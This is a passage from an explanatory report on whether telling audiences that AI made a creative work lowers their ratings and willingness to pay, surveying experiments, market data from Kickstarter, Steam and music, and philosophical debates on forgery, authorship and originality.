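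The near-identical figures are a problem for anyone who wants disclosure to be fair to authors like Anna, who used a model only to correct her spelling. Readers treated a person working with AI no better than AI working alone, and three other experiments also found no reliable difference between the two. None of the labels showed how much the model had done. Readers might judge an author less harshly if the label were "AI only checked the spelling", but these experiments didn't test that. If a rule let Anna give only a vague notice that she had used AI, she would have a good reason not to give one.

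### Attempts to reduce it

Raj, Berg and Seamans tried many other ways of changing the penalty:

- They compared poems with prose, emotional pieces with neutral ones, and first-person narrators with third-person ones. Some combinations gave weak differences, but none gave a consistent one.
- They asked some people to judge a piece as art and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. The penalty was about the same for both groups.
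- They had people read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities before they read the story, which made no reliable difference.
- They gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. In one experiment this made the penalty larger, but two repeats with about 900 people each found no such effect.

Berg called the penalty "incredibly 'sticky'" in an interview with Michigan Ross. That description fits the overall pattern, but not every result. An experiment with 2,755 people found a fall in enjoyment but no clear fall in creativity or quality. In the first experiment on humanizing the AI, the plain AI label had no reliable effect on appeal among 864 people. Experiments can miss a small effect by chance, so these results are compatible with a real penalty, but they show that it is not large enough to appear in every experiment.

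Each attempt changed the story, the description of the AI or the instructions, and lasted only a few minutes. A reader who has used AI every day for two years, or whose favorite novelist openly works with it, has had a different kind of exposure. The experiments ended in June 2024, and the penalty showed no clear sign of fading before then. Michigan Ross describes the penalty's future as an open question. Haverals and Martin still found an effect of labels in data they collected between April and June 2025, but they used a different method, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared.

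### Authenticity and effort

To find out why readers gave lower ratings, Raj, Berg and Seamans also asked them about other qualities, such as how authentic a piece seemed or how much effort had gone into it. They then used a mediation analysis. Suppose readers rate a story lower under the AI label and also find it less authentic. Roughly, the researchers compare readers who gave the same authenticity score but saw different labels. If they like the story equally well, the label seems to have lowered its appeal by making it look less authentic.

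Perceived authenticity passed this test in every experiment that measured it. In the experiment with alien characters, perceived effort best explained the penalty. Among people who thought a story took the same amount of effort, those who believed AI had written it liked it more. A sense that AI threatens human identity did not explain the penalty in either experiment that measured it, which counts against the idea that readers were mainly defending their own kind.

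The researchers favor authenticity as the explanation for the penalty, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the penalty exists. They assigned the labels at random, but readers rated authenticity themselves, so someone who disliked a story for any reason might have given it low scores for authenticity, effort and appeal together. In one experiment, humanness, meaningfulness, emotional response, authenticity and effort each accounted for the penalty when the researchers considered them separately. These are more likely to be overlapping measures of one general impression than five distinct causes.

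Authenticity scores are also hard to interpret. Many people would call a story inauthentic simply because a machine wrote it, so a low score may only show that they read the label. Effort is easier to test because a researcher could vary what readers are told about it. Ben, who spent months rewriting a model's draft, could say so on the cover. Giving the same novel to two groups and telling only one about those months would show whether readers give credit for the work. It would also help show what they object to, which matters in deciding whether the penalty is a mistake or a reasonable response.

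### What labels change in a picture

Visual art allows a finer division of the penalty, because researchers have asked viewers about so many aspects of it. De Rooij's *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies into a pooled estimate. De Rooij sorted these results into three groups:

| What viewers judged | Studies | Results combined | Effect of knowing that AI was used |
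|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as color and brightness | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
| Emotion and value | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |
| Knowledge and meaning | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |

By convention, a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations and a moderate one about 0.5. These are benchmarks, not de Rooij's own estimates. With a gap of 0.2, a typical viewer who believes AI made a picture gives it a lower score than about 58% of viewers who don't. With a gap of 0.5, that figure is about 69%.

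A plausible explanation is that some judgements about art depend more than others on someone having made it. Viewers can see the blue of a painted sky whoever made the picture. But someone who wonders why the painter left one window dark is asking about a decision, and if a model produced the window, there may have been no decision. Someone who wants a print to match the sofa would then lose little by learning that AI made it, and less than someone who wants a picture to think about.

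Another possible explanation is that "how meaningful is this?" is a vague question, so any hint may sway the answer, whereas people can check whether a picture is bright by looking at it. The estimate for perception also comes from only six studies. The contrast between value and meaning is based on much more data, and it suggests that asking people how much they like a work can miss part of a label's effect. Most of the fiction experiments asked about quality, enjoyment or appeal. When Raj, Berg and Seamans also asked how profound and meaningful a piece was, the AI label lowered those scores as well.

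De Rooij sees the penalty as less settled than Raj, Berg and Seamans do. The results varied more between studies than chance would explain, even after de Rooij had allowed for differences such as the style of art and the setting. De Rooij concludes that the bias is "unlikely to be a structural phenomenon", meaning it isn't a fixed part of how people respond to art. The two conclusions can be reconciled because the research differed in scope. Raj, Berg and Seamans failed to change the penalty within one kind of test, using short texts and paid online participants. De Rooij compared many kinds of picture, audience and setting, and found that the penalty depended on them.

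The size of the penalty also varied with viewers' age, which de Rooij takes as a sign of a generational shift. If so, the penalty may shrink as today's younger viewers replace older ones. But a comparison of age groups at one time can't show whether people will keep their attitudes as they grow older. Raj, Berg and Seamans found that the penalty for writing didn't vary consistently with age or other demographics. However, the average age was between 32 and 37 in all but one of their experiments, so their samples weren't well suited to finding differences among older readers.

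### From a survey to a bookshop

Raj, Berg and Seamans paid participants between $1 and $1.75 to read one short piece and answer questions about it. People reading a novel have many hours to become attached to a character, forget the notice on the cover, or look for signs that a machine wrote it. The penalty might therefore fade or grow over the course of the book, and it is hard to predict which from single readings of short works.

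The experimenters also supplied the labels, stated them plainly and had no obvious reason to lie. A buyer may overlook small print or doubt a seller who says a person wrote the book. Seeing a label with a story also differs from learning later who wrote it. When the reader learned after a week that a model had written a story she enjoyed, the news could change her opinion of the story but not how she had read it.

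The most important difference may be that participants had agreed to read whatever the researchers gave them. A customer who sees "AI-generated" on a cover can put the book back. Any average of opinions about the text leaves out readers who would do so, including some who might have liked it as much as anyone.

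## What people pay when told that AI made the work

Readers give up nothing when they rate a story lower, so ratings can't show whether they would give up anything to have a human author. Economists measure that with willingness to pay, the most money or time a person would give up to have something. Abel and Johnson (2025) measured it in *AI Bias for Creative Writing* by stopping people halfway through a short story and asking what they would pay to read the rest.

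### Half a story

In December 2024 the two researchers recruited 654 Americans who matched the national population in age, race and gender. Everyone read a short biography of the novelist Jason Brown and expected to read an unpublished story representative of his work. GPT-4 had written the story after summarizing Brown's style. The researchers told half the participants that ChatGPT had written it and let the rest believe that Brown had.

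In the story, a professor who can't finish his novel gets an email from a student who has used AI to find ideas for an assignment. The text broke off as he began his reply. Participants then made two bids for the ending, one of money from a 50-cent bonus and one of time, up to six minutes, spent typing out a text.

### Why an honest bid pays

If a reader expects to pay whatever price she names, she has a reason to name less than the ending is worth to her. Abel and Johnson removed that reason by using a method devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The reader first states the most she would pay, and then a price is drawn at random. If the drawn price is no higher than her maximum, she pays the drawn price and reads the ending. If it is higher, she pays nothing and doesn't get to read it.

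Suppose the ending is worth 20 cents to her. If she bids 20, she buys it only when the price leaves her no worse off, and she never misses a bargain. Bidding 30 would change the outcome only if the price fell between 20 and 30, and then she would overpay. Bidding 10 would change it only if the price fell between 10 and 20, and then she would miss a bargain.

The incentive to bid honestly is small, so some people may not have thought hard about their bids. If every price from 0 to 50 cents is equally likely, someone who values the ending at *v* cents and bids *b* gains (*vb* − *b*²/2)/50 cents on average, which is highest when *b* equals *v*. For the reader above, an honest bid earns 4 cents on average, and a bid of 10 or 30 cents earns 3. Misstating her value by ten cents therefore costs her about one cent, and less given the chance that the draw would use her time bid instead.

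The bids still had consequences. The draw set the required typing time at one minute, and the 542 people who had bid at least that much were given the ending and the typing task.

### Lower ratings, similar bids

| Measure | Readers told "Jason Brown" | Difference when told "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|
| Money bid | 18.0 cents | −0.2 cents |
| Work bid | 2.34 minutes | −0.04 minutes |
| Time spent on the first part | 162 seconds | −4 seconds (about 2%) |
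| Authenticity of the narrator, 0 to 10 | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Combined rating | | −0.28 standard deviations |

Only the two differences in ratings are larger than chance would easily produce. In The Bowdoin Orient's *Creative machine* (2026), Abel says the result for bids "really surprised us".

Abel and Johnson also asked participants whether they would have bid differently if the other kind of author had written the story. Most (61.9%) said no, 36.6% said they would have paid more for human writing, and 1.5% said they would have paid more for AI writing. Those who said they valued human writing more rated the story half a standard deviation lower under the AI label, but bid almost the same under either label. In an article quoted in Porter's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*, the researchers conclude that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are".

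The published figures support a weaker conclusion. Across all participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a bid 4.8 cents higher. If that relationship held for the label's effect, a fall in ratings of 0.28 standard deviations would have lowered bids by only about 1.3 cents. The margin of error on the difference in bids runs from a fall of 2.8 cents to a rise of 2.3 cents, so the experiment can't distinguish the expected fall from no change. For the about 240 people who said they would pay more for human writing, the expected fall is about 2.4 cents and the margin is wider, roughly four cents either way. The experiment does provide evidence against a large premium for human authorship, since a label effect of much more than 15% of the average bid would probably have shown up.

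### Weak values or a weak test

People may care less than they say. The share who profess a preference for human work varies widely with the question. According to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026), 88% of consumers prefer human-made music in the abstract. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Abel and Johnson's figure was 36.6%, among people who had just read a particular story and bid on it. The samples and questions differ, but one would expect this pattern if the preference weakens as people get closer to an actual purchase.

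The test may also have missed a preference for human writing that people would act on in other settings. By the midpoint, readers may want to know what the professor writes back, whoever wrote the story. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that their result may not apply to the decision to start reading. They partly address this with reading time, since participants could have skimmed from the first line, but the participants had already agreed to read the story for pay.

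The experiment also offered no other story to choose. A reader loyal to human authors could show it only by bidding less for an ending she wanted, whereas in a bookshop she could pick a different book. Dibia cites research that found distrust of AI writing where people believed human and AI texts were mixed together, as they are in a shop. The bid also came out of the reader's own bonus and added nothing to Brown's income. Among those who said they would pay more for human writing, 63.9% gave writers' livelihoods as a reason, but the experiment gave them no way to act on it.

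Privacy is a less convincing explanation. In the Dayton research, listeners rated a song just as highly when they thought AI had made it, but they were 15–25% less willing to endorse it. This suggests that some people reject AI work mainly when others can see their choice. However, a parallel test with poetry found no such effect, so there is little reason to expect one for a short story.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) addressed several of these objections in a computer-game experiment with 1,025 participants. People bid up to a dollar to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of a plain one. People working with an AI coding agent made some of the redesigns, and AI alone made the others. On average, people bid 6.8 cents more for the AI-only games without labels and 6.0 cents more with labels. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer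 made no detectable difference either.

However, the coding agent also wrote the code for the human designers' games, so every game in the study was AI-generated in the sense used here. The result is evidence about whether buyers will pay for a person's direction of a model, and it may not carry over to a novel that someone wrote alone. It is also imprecise, since the reported statistics imply a margin of about six cents either way on the label's effect, and the average bid for the human-designed games in the first study was 37 cents.

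In music, disclosure did lower willingness to pay. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, tested 1,248 German-speaking listeners of pop and electronic dance music, varying both who had made a song and whether the listener was told. Listeners generally couldn't tell AI songs from human ones, and they valued them equally when not told who had made them. According to the researchers' summary in ProMarket, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), pop listeners accounted for most of the fall, perhaps because they care more about the singer, while dance audiences are used to electronic sound. The absence of a clear effect on bids for one short story therefore can't be generalized to all creative work.

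*Valuing AI Art* (2026) describes a planned experiment with stakes in pounds rather than cents. Groups of four people, each with £12 to spend, will bid in auctions for art prints or for mugs printed with haiku. The highest bidder will pay the second-highest bid, so people again do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Each person will see only human work or only AI work, so even this design won't show what buyers do when they see both.

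### Pledges on Kickstarter

Real customers also decide whether to look at a product at all. On August 29, 2023, Kickstarter, where people pledge money to projects that mostly don't exist yet, began requiring creators to state publicly how they used AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) examined 35,832 campaigns that ended in the year before or the year after. It subtracted the change in funding for all other campaigns from the change for AI-related ones, so that a general slump would cancel out. By this measure, the rule reduced AI-related campaigns' funding by 39.8%, their number of backers by 23.9%, and their chance of reaching their funding goal by 5.7 percentage points.

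The two groups had followed similar trends before the rule, which supports the comparison. Its weakness is that Wang and Liang identified AI-related campaigns by searching titles and descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and "ChatGPT". About 15% of campaigns matched. If the share was the same after the rule, about 3,000 later campaigns counted as AI-related, but only 1,220 carried a disclosure. Part of the fall could therefore have had another cause, such as fading enthusiasm for AI products. When Wang and Liang looked only at campaigns that disclosed AI use, and matched them with similar earlier ones, the estimated fall in funds grew to about 63%. That makes the notices a likelier cause, but it doesn't rule out fading enthusiasm.

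Kickstarter's projects include technology as well as creative work, and backers can't inspect what they are paying for. An AI notice may therefore change their guess about a project's quality, which is different from caring how it was made. In a follow-up experiment, people's willingness to pledge averaged 1.9 on a seven-point scale when a project relied heavily on AI and 4.6 when it used AI lightly, mainly because they thought the heavy user was less competent. In another, a specific, detailed disclosure scored 4.8 and a vague one 3.2. Each experiment had fewer than 70 people, but the results suggest that Anna, whose model only corrected her spelling, would do well to say exactly that.

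### Reviews on Steam

Steam, the largest shop for PC games, shows buyers a developer's statement about AI use. Its sales figures are private, so Burton (2025), in *AI in Games*, used the number of reviews in a game's first month as a stand-in. The sample was 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% disclosed AI use (PC Gamer, *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*). Those games averaged four reviews, compared with seven for the others (Digital Citizen, *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less*). After Burton allowed for the publisher, the developer's experience and the type of game, the gap grew to about 53%. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, fragwyz compared games launched in the same month and found that those with an AI notice were about 55% as likely as the rest to reach 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales.

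Burton estimated the effect of using AI, not of telling buyers about it. A game with careless AI artwork might sell badly even if buyers were never told. Burton calculates that a hidden cause could explain the gap only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and cut reviews by 22%. A tight budget could plausibly do both. PC Gamer reports that AI severely hurt promising games and made no difference to low-quality ones, but few people would have bought the low-quality games anyway.

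An AI notice evidently doesn't stop people from buying games. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) cites an estimate of $660 million in combined sales for games that disclosed AI, and finds that the median share of positive reviews was 85.9% among those with at least ten reviews. These figures can't show what the games would have earned without the notice, and most of the reviews come from players it didn't put off.

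### Videos, songs and books

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of TikTok, has the advantage of comparing AI work with other AI work. It reports no statistically significant difference in engagement between labeled and unlabeled AI videos. But creators had added nearly all the labels themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Watching a video also takes only a few seconds, so engagement may not reflect what people would pay.

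Evidence from music streaming is mostly anecdotal. The Velvet Sundown posed on Spotify as a 1970s-style rock band until its AI origin came out in July 2025 (UPM, *AI impact on the music industry*, 2025). Its monthly audience rose from about 300,000 to 1.3 million during the press coverage, according to Radio X. The publicity probably brought in curious listeners who would never have seen an ordinary label. Spotify announced its "AI Personas" label for artist profiles only in August 2026 (Carman, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, 2026), so researchers have had little time to compare listening before and after it.

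There is no field evidence for books, partly because Amazon keeps authors' declarations of AI use private. Abel and Johnson noted in January 2025 that nobody had studied how AI labels affect book sales. A shop could test this by telling a random half of its visitors that a novel is AI-generated and comparing how many in each half buy it.

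## The Neruda imitation and the perfect forgery

Experiments on ratings and bids show how people react when they learn that AI made a work, but not whether they are right to react that way. If someone pays more for a novel because a person wrote it, we can't tell from her bid whether she is responding to something valuable or paying extra for nothing.

The economist Tyler Cowen suspects that much of this attachment is sentiment. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Cowen guessed that within a year a model would write a poem as good as the median poem by Pablo Neruda, the Chilean Nobel laureate. He expected models to reach 8.8 on a ten-point scale within a few years and doubted they would ever reach 10. On the podcast Wisdom of Crowds, he said that models already match the median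 Neruda poem. He added that someone can still insist that only the real poem means anything to her, but that a generation that grows up with AI "won't have the same sentimental attachment to the real Pablo Neruda".

This combines a judgement about quality with a prediction about taste, and even if both are correct, the attachment may not be a mistake. A generation could also stop caring whether children sewed its clothes, and that wouldn't make the earlier concern silly. Calling the attachment "sentimental" also implies that it is a feeling readers bring to the poem without any basis in the poem's worth, and that claim needs an argument.

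Santiago Ramos replied to Cowen in an essay for Wisdom of Crowds. He accepts that ChatGPT can write a Neruda pastiche that might fool a non-expert. One of his examples is Neruda's poem about his dead dog. In it the poet, a materialist, expects no heaven for people but believes in one for the dog. Ramos once posted the poem in a family chat after his aunt's dog had died, partly to annoy her and partly, on the most generous reading of his motives, to make her care about death. Ramos says Neruda wrote the poem because he cared about death, and people read it because they do too. He thinks that if readers stop caring who wrote a poem, they will treat poetry like a hat or an energy drink, whose designer hardly anyone wonders about.

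A good imitation would probably have annoyed the aunt just as much. Readers also accept poems whose "I" is invented, and Neruda could have made up the dog, so the poem doesn't need to tell a true story. But the imitation lacks a person who expected to die and chose to say this about it. Cowen and Ramos disagree about whether that makes the imitation worth less.

### The argument in steps

The argument that Cowen would need goes roughly like this:

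1. A work's artistic value depends only on what readers can perceive in it.
2. Readers can't tell an AI imitation from a poem by Neruda.
3. If readers can't tell two works apart, they perceive the same things in both.
4. So the imitation and the poem have the same artistic value.
5. So it is irrelevant to that value who wrote them.

In *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination*, the philosopher Robert Hopkins examines a closely related argument, which he calls Manifestationism. On this view, a feature matters aesthetically only if it is part of people's experience of a work, and it is part of their experience only if they can tell works that have it from works that don't. Much of what people value in art fails this test. Ground-breaking originality, for example, depends on what other artists had already done, which nobody can see by looking at a single canvas, so either originality doesn't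 matter aesthetically or the test is wrong.

The argument also has a simpler fault when applied to the blind tests. An imitation of Neruda is a different poem with different words, and a reader who can't tell which of the two is Neruda's can still see that they differ, as the readers in the poetry study evidently did. Her failure to name the author doesn't show that she perceives the same things in both, so it doesn't follow that the poems have equal value. Equal scores wouldn't show that she perceives the same things either, since two films can both deserve seven out of ten and have almost nothing in common.

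A defender can repair the argument by making a weaker claim, that readers don't perceive authorship. If a poem's value depends only on what readers can perceive, authorship can't raise or lower it. This version allows the two poems to differ in other ways, and doesn't require them to be equally good, but it depends almost entirely on that premise about value.

### Why the author might not matter

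That premise has a long history in literary criticism. In *The Intentional Fallacy*, Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) argued that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeds. They reasoned that a poem shows whether the poet carried out his plan, and that his diary can't make up for a failure to do so. Poetry Foundation's *On the Intentional Fallacy* (2008) quotes their claim that a poem is "detached from the author at birth" and belongs to the public. A plan is also of little use to readers if the poet abandons it. The same article recalls the poet Jack Spicer's remark that you might start a poem about the Vietnam War and end up writing one about skating in Vermont.

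The French critic Roland Barthes went further in "The Death of the Author" (1967). He described a text as a fabric of quotations from many sources, which comes together in the reader and not in the writer. That could almost describe a language model's output. But both essays attacked critics who treated an author's life or plans as the key to a work. Wimsatt and Beardsley still allowed that a poet's habitual use of a word could help explain what it means in a poem. A reader can agree with both essays about interpretation and still want somebody to have written the text.

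Forgery is a closer parallel to hidden AI use, because people have admired forged works while believing something false about their origin. Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* tells the best-known story. The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren, angry that critics had ignored his talent, painted *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* in the style of Vermeer. When a Rotterdam museum unveiled it in 1937, a leading authority called it Vermeer's masterpiece and praised its magnificent colors. Van Meegeren went on to forge more than a dozen old masters. He confessed only after the war, when one of his forgeries had turned up in Hermann Göring's collection and he was on trial for selling a national treasure to the enemy. Some critics refused to believe him. The confession did not change the painting, so if its colors were magnificent in 1937, they were still magnificent afterwards.

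The writer Arthur Koestler concluded that someone who pays a fortune for an original drawing but has no interest in an indistinguishable reproduction is confused or a snob. The philosopher Alfred Lessing was more moderate. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, explains that for Lessing a forgery may have all the aesthetic value of a genuine work but lacks originality, which is an artistic fault. Van Meegeren's fake Vermeers have this fault because they repeat what Vermeer had done three hundred years earlier. Irvin objects that this doesn't explain what is wrong with forgery. If Braque had passed off his own Cubist paintings as Picasso's, they would have been forgeries even though their style suited their date, and many artists openly borrow old styles without forging anything.

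Lessing supports Cowen only in part, because he accepts that originality has value and that nobody can find it by inspecting the object alone. If he is right, the premise about perception holds only for aesthetic value in a narrow sense, the value of how a thing looks or sounds. An imitation could equal a Neruda poem in that sense and still contribute much less to poetry. To dismiss interest in the poet as sentimental, Cowen would have to show that the narrow kind of value is the only kind.

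### What knowledge lets a viewer see

Nelson Goodman, in *Languages of Art* (1968), disputed even the narrow claim. Suppose a laboratory tells a museum visitor which of two paintings is a forgery, although she can see no difference between them. In a passage that Hopkins quotes, Goodman says that knowing this already makes an aesthetic difference to her. What she has been told is evidence of a difference that she may learn to see, so her looking becomes practice for seeing it, which changes what she looks for.

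Van Meegeren's career supports Goodman. While experts accepted the forgeries, they compared each newly discovered "Vermeer" with a body of work that already included some fakes. Dutton, following Goodman, suggests that every accepted forgery made the next one more plausible, even as van Meegeren's mannerisms increased. Once experts grouped the forgeries separately, the mannerisms were easy to spot. The later forgeries now look so unlike Vermeer's work that people wonder how anyone was fooled.

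Something similar seems to happen with AI prose, since people who use language models for writing every day are unusually good at recognizing it. A reader who knows which poems came from a model can begin to notice its habits. Without that information, she can't check her guesses, however closely she reads. By Goodman's argument, then, a label is useful even to a reader who cares only about the words on the page.

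Irvin adds that undetected forgeries distort people's understanding of genuine works. If AI imitations circulated under Neruda's name, readers would form their idea of Neruda partly from the imitations. Cowen's future generation might then feel no attachment to the real poet because it had never read his poems apart from the imitations.

Goodman's defence works only if someone could eventually find a difference. Hopkins points out that if nobody could ever tell two paintings apart, looking harder would not train anyone to do so, and Goodman would have no good reason to say they differ aesthetically. Perfect copies of paintings are rare, but a copy of a poem can easily match it letter for letter.

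### Identical works with different meanings

Jorge Luis Borges imagined such a case in the story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*" (1939). Menard, a modern French writer, sets out to write parts of *Don Quixote* without copying them and produces passages identical to those of Cervantes. The narrator nevertheless finds them very different. He considers Menard's Spanish archaic and affected, whereas Cervantes wrote naturally in the Spanish of his time. He reads the phrase calling history the mother of truth as conventional praise from a seventeenth-century writer but a startling philosophical claim from a contemporary of William James. The narrator is a comic figure, and Borges may be mocking this kind of criticism as much as illustrating it, but the point about archaic Spanish is hard to deny.

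Danto's paper "The Transfiguration of the Commonplace" begins with real works shown in galleries that consist of no more than a square of primed canvas or a plain, badly finished box. In a later book with the same title, Danto imagines a set of identical red squares. One is a history painting of the Red Sea after it has closed over Pharaoh's army, while others are a still life, a landscape and a minimalist abstraction. A viewer can sensibly ask where the Egyptians are in the Red Sea painting, but not in the abstraction.

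Suppose a model that had never seen Neruda's dog poem happened to produce it word for word. Neruda was a committed communist, so when he calls himself a materialist and then allows his dog a heaven, he makes a concession against his own beliefs. In the model's text, the same words would at most describe an invented speaker's beliefs. The two poems would therefore differ in meaning, but that doesn't show which is better. Borges's narrator considers Menard's Quixote far richer than Cervantes's identical text, and some readers might find a machine's lines about mortality interesting in a way that Neruda's are not.

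Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) explains how a belief about a work can change how it looks. Walton imagines a society without paintings that makes "guernicas", which share the colors and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but stick out from the wall like relief maps. Picasso's picture seems violent and dynamic to us, but Walton supposes that these people would find it cold and lifeless, or perhaps restful, and that its flatness, which we take for granted, would strike them most (the passage is reproduced in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression*, 2020). Walton still thought some ways of seeing a work were better than others. The right category depends partly on what the artist intended and on which categories the artist's society recognized. In our world *Guernica* is a painting, so it really is violent and dynamic. In *Aesthetic Properties*, Walton later discussed forgeries and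 computer-generated music in the style of Brahms as cases where people may make perceptual mistakes.

AI poems fit these criteria badly. A model's poem may reflect its user's intention only loosely, and AI poetry is not yet a settled category with its own standards. A plain line that seems restrained in Neruda may look like a default when a chatbot writes it. Without an established category for the chatbot's line, it is hard to say whether a critic who calls it flat is mistaken.

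Hopkins uses Walton's idea to explain how perfect doubles can differ. A viewer can see the same picture as ground-breaking or derivative, depending on what she compares it with, and the facts about its history determine which experience is accurate. Hopkins concedes he hasn't proved that people can experience a work as original rather than merely know that it is. A sceptic could insist that people only ever know a work is original. But that would make originality worthless only if value has to be perceptible, which is the premise in dispute.

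### Art as something that someone did

Dutton gives a more direct reason to care about origins. A listener named Smith admires a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études* for its speed, until Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. The sound is the same, but Smith was admiring a feat of playing that nobody had performed. Dutton thinks that every work of art is partly a performance, because it shows how somebody solved a problem. Fifteenth-century Italian painters had to give the Virgin a red robe and a blue cloak, colors that are hard to harmonize. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, and Filippino Lippi covered the robe with the cloak. A viewer who doesn't know the rule may enjoy the colors but miss how the painters solved the problem.

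Dutton holds that forgery is artistically wrong because it misrepresents an achievement, and a false signature is only one way to do that. A musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece he composed beforehand misleads the audience about what he is doing, though every note is his own. This example is closer to hidden AI use than van Meegeren's fakes are. Readers will credit Carla, who published a model's novel under her own name, with sentences she didn't write, even though she didn't borrow anyone else's reputation. Dutton's account doesn't make her novel worthless. He had no objection to sped-up recordings if listeners knew about them, and he imagined record sleeves that credited the engineers. By the same reasoning, Carla should describe accurately what she did.

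Some words of praise also apply only to things that someone made. Dutton borrows an example from the philosopher John Dewey, in which people admire an object as a primitive artifact until they learn that it is an accident of nature. They can still call it jagged or graceful, but no longer witty or economical. Walton jokes that even if God made the Grand Canyon, it is hardly an achievement for someone all-powerful. Readers may similarly like a sonnet that a model wrote in two seconds, yet find little to admire in how it was made.

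Altman told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that models would reach 10 "and you won't care", because people care that a person produced a great work. Cowen said he would care. Altman compared this to chess, where computers have long beaten the best players but the players remain obsessed with beating each other. But most poetry, unlike chess, isn't a contest between people. The Common Reader's *How long until AI writes a great poem?* rejects the comparison on the grounds that people value art for being beautiful, strange and disarming. It leaves open whether they will appreciate poems that no human made. The blind tests partly answer that question by showing that readers can appreciate such poems when they don't know a machine wrote them.

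The achievement theory goes wrong if it treats difficulty as merit. Irvin imagines a painter with failing eyesight who works through a magnifying glass and leaves two passages that don't match because he can't see the whole canvas in fine detail at once. Viewers who learn this may blame the painter less, but the mismatch is still a flaw. Similarly, if Ben's chapter is dull, the months he spent rewriting it don't make it interesting.

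Dutton also claims that the concept of art itself includes reference to a work's origins. Gregory Currie's *An Ontology of Art* (1989) similarly counts the way an artist arrived at a work as part of the work, so identical texts with different histories can be different works. These claims don't refute Cowen, who could give up the word "art" and say that future readers will simply enjoy the texts. Defining art this way separates the text from the artist's achievement but doesn't establish which of them readers should care about.

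### Originals and duplicates in experiments

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people think as Dutton does. *Art and authenticity* (2012), by George Newman and Paul Bloom, reports five experiments in which people considered an imaginary original and its duplicate. The researchers varied the type of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and the circumstances in which each was made. They wanted to know whether people value an original as a unique creative performance, and whether people feel that the artist's touch gives it a special quality, an idea psychologists call contagion. The British Psychological Society reports that both influenced how people valued originals.

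Neruda never touched the paperback copies of his poems, so contagion can't explain why anyone would prefer them to an imitation, though creative performance might. *The Mind in the Object* is closer to the case of AI because its experiments varied whether an object's symbolic content came from a person or from software. The source affected how people valued symbolic objects, but not functional or merely aesthetic ones. Neither physical touch nor creative performance could account for the effect. People may therefore value a sign that someone meant something by a work, apart from the skill it took to make. That would fit de Rooij's finding that AI labels lower judgements of a picture's meaning more than judgements of its color.

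These experiments describe what people value, but people can value things for bad reasons. *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that contagion may be rooted in magical thinking but does not clearly lead people to misjudge art. The Creativity Post's *The Value of Authenticity and Irreplaceability* takes the stricter view that evaluation should start with an object's authenticity but not stop there. On that view, anyone who prefers the human poem should be able to say what its origin adds.

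### A letter from a friend

Suppose a woman's father dies and a friend sends her a handwritten letter. A machine makes a copy that matches it down to the pressure of the pen, and somebody shuffles the two. Neither she nor a laboratory can tell them apart. Many people in her position would still want the one their friend wrote. A defender of the argument could say this is attachment to a keepsake and has no bearing on the letter's worth as writing.

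Suppose the condolences come by email, so there is no keepsake. The friend might write the email, or an automatic service might find the death notice and send the same words in the friend's name without the friend's knowledge. Neither email is a copy of the other, and both would comfort the bereaved woman equally until she learned where they came from. But the automatic email would mislead her into believing that her friend had thought of her, which is true only in the first case.

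Her failure to tell the emails apart shows that the difference in value doesn't lie in the words. There can still be a difference, because she valued something her friend did. The argument against one works only if value lies entirely in what a reader perceives, which anyone who cares about authorship denies. Blind tests can't show that it does, because they remove the information on which any other kind of value would depend.

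A paperback of Neruda is like a forwarded copy of the friend's email, since the reader still gets what he chose to say. An AI imitation under his name is more like the automatic message. The comparison is limited because the friend was writing to this woman in particular, while Neruda didn't know his readers. The emails show that things nobody can tell apart can differ in value, but they don't prove that poems have the kind of value that letters do. For Ramos, reading Neruda clearly involves hearing from another person who has to face death. Someone who wants a limerick for a birthday card may not want that, and she isn't making a mistake either.

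### When a lower rating is a mistake

Even a good reason to care about authorship doesn't justify every low score, because readers rate different kinds of qualities. Lowering a score because of who the author is may be reasonable if authorship is relevant to the quality being rated, but is otherwise a mistake.

| What readers judge | Does authorship bear on it? | What a lower score under a true AI label suggests |
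|---|---|---|
| Rhythm or grammar of the same sentences | No | An error by at least one group of readers |
| Effort | Yes | A reason, if readers know how much work a person did |
| Sincerity | Yes, if the work presents feelings as the author's own | A reason |
| Originality | Partly, because it depends on what the maker drew on | Possibly a reason |
| Enjoyment | It can affect the experience itself | Neither, without knowing why enjoyment fell |

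A stanza has the same pattern of stresses whoever wrote it. If one group scores its rhythm 6 under Neruda's name and a similar group scores it 5 under a model's, at least one group has misjudged it. The first group may have scored it too high because the famous name impressed them. The Queneau experiment, in which labels affected judgements of style, is probably the clearest example of such an error. On Walton's theory, however, a broken line might sound halting in a grieving poet's work and clumsy in a program's, so authorship may affect what a rhythm expresses even though it can't affect the number of beats.

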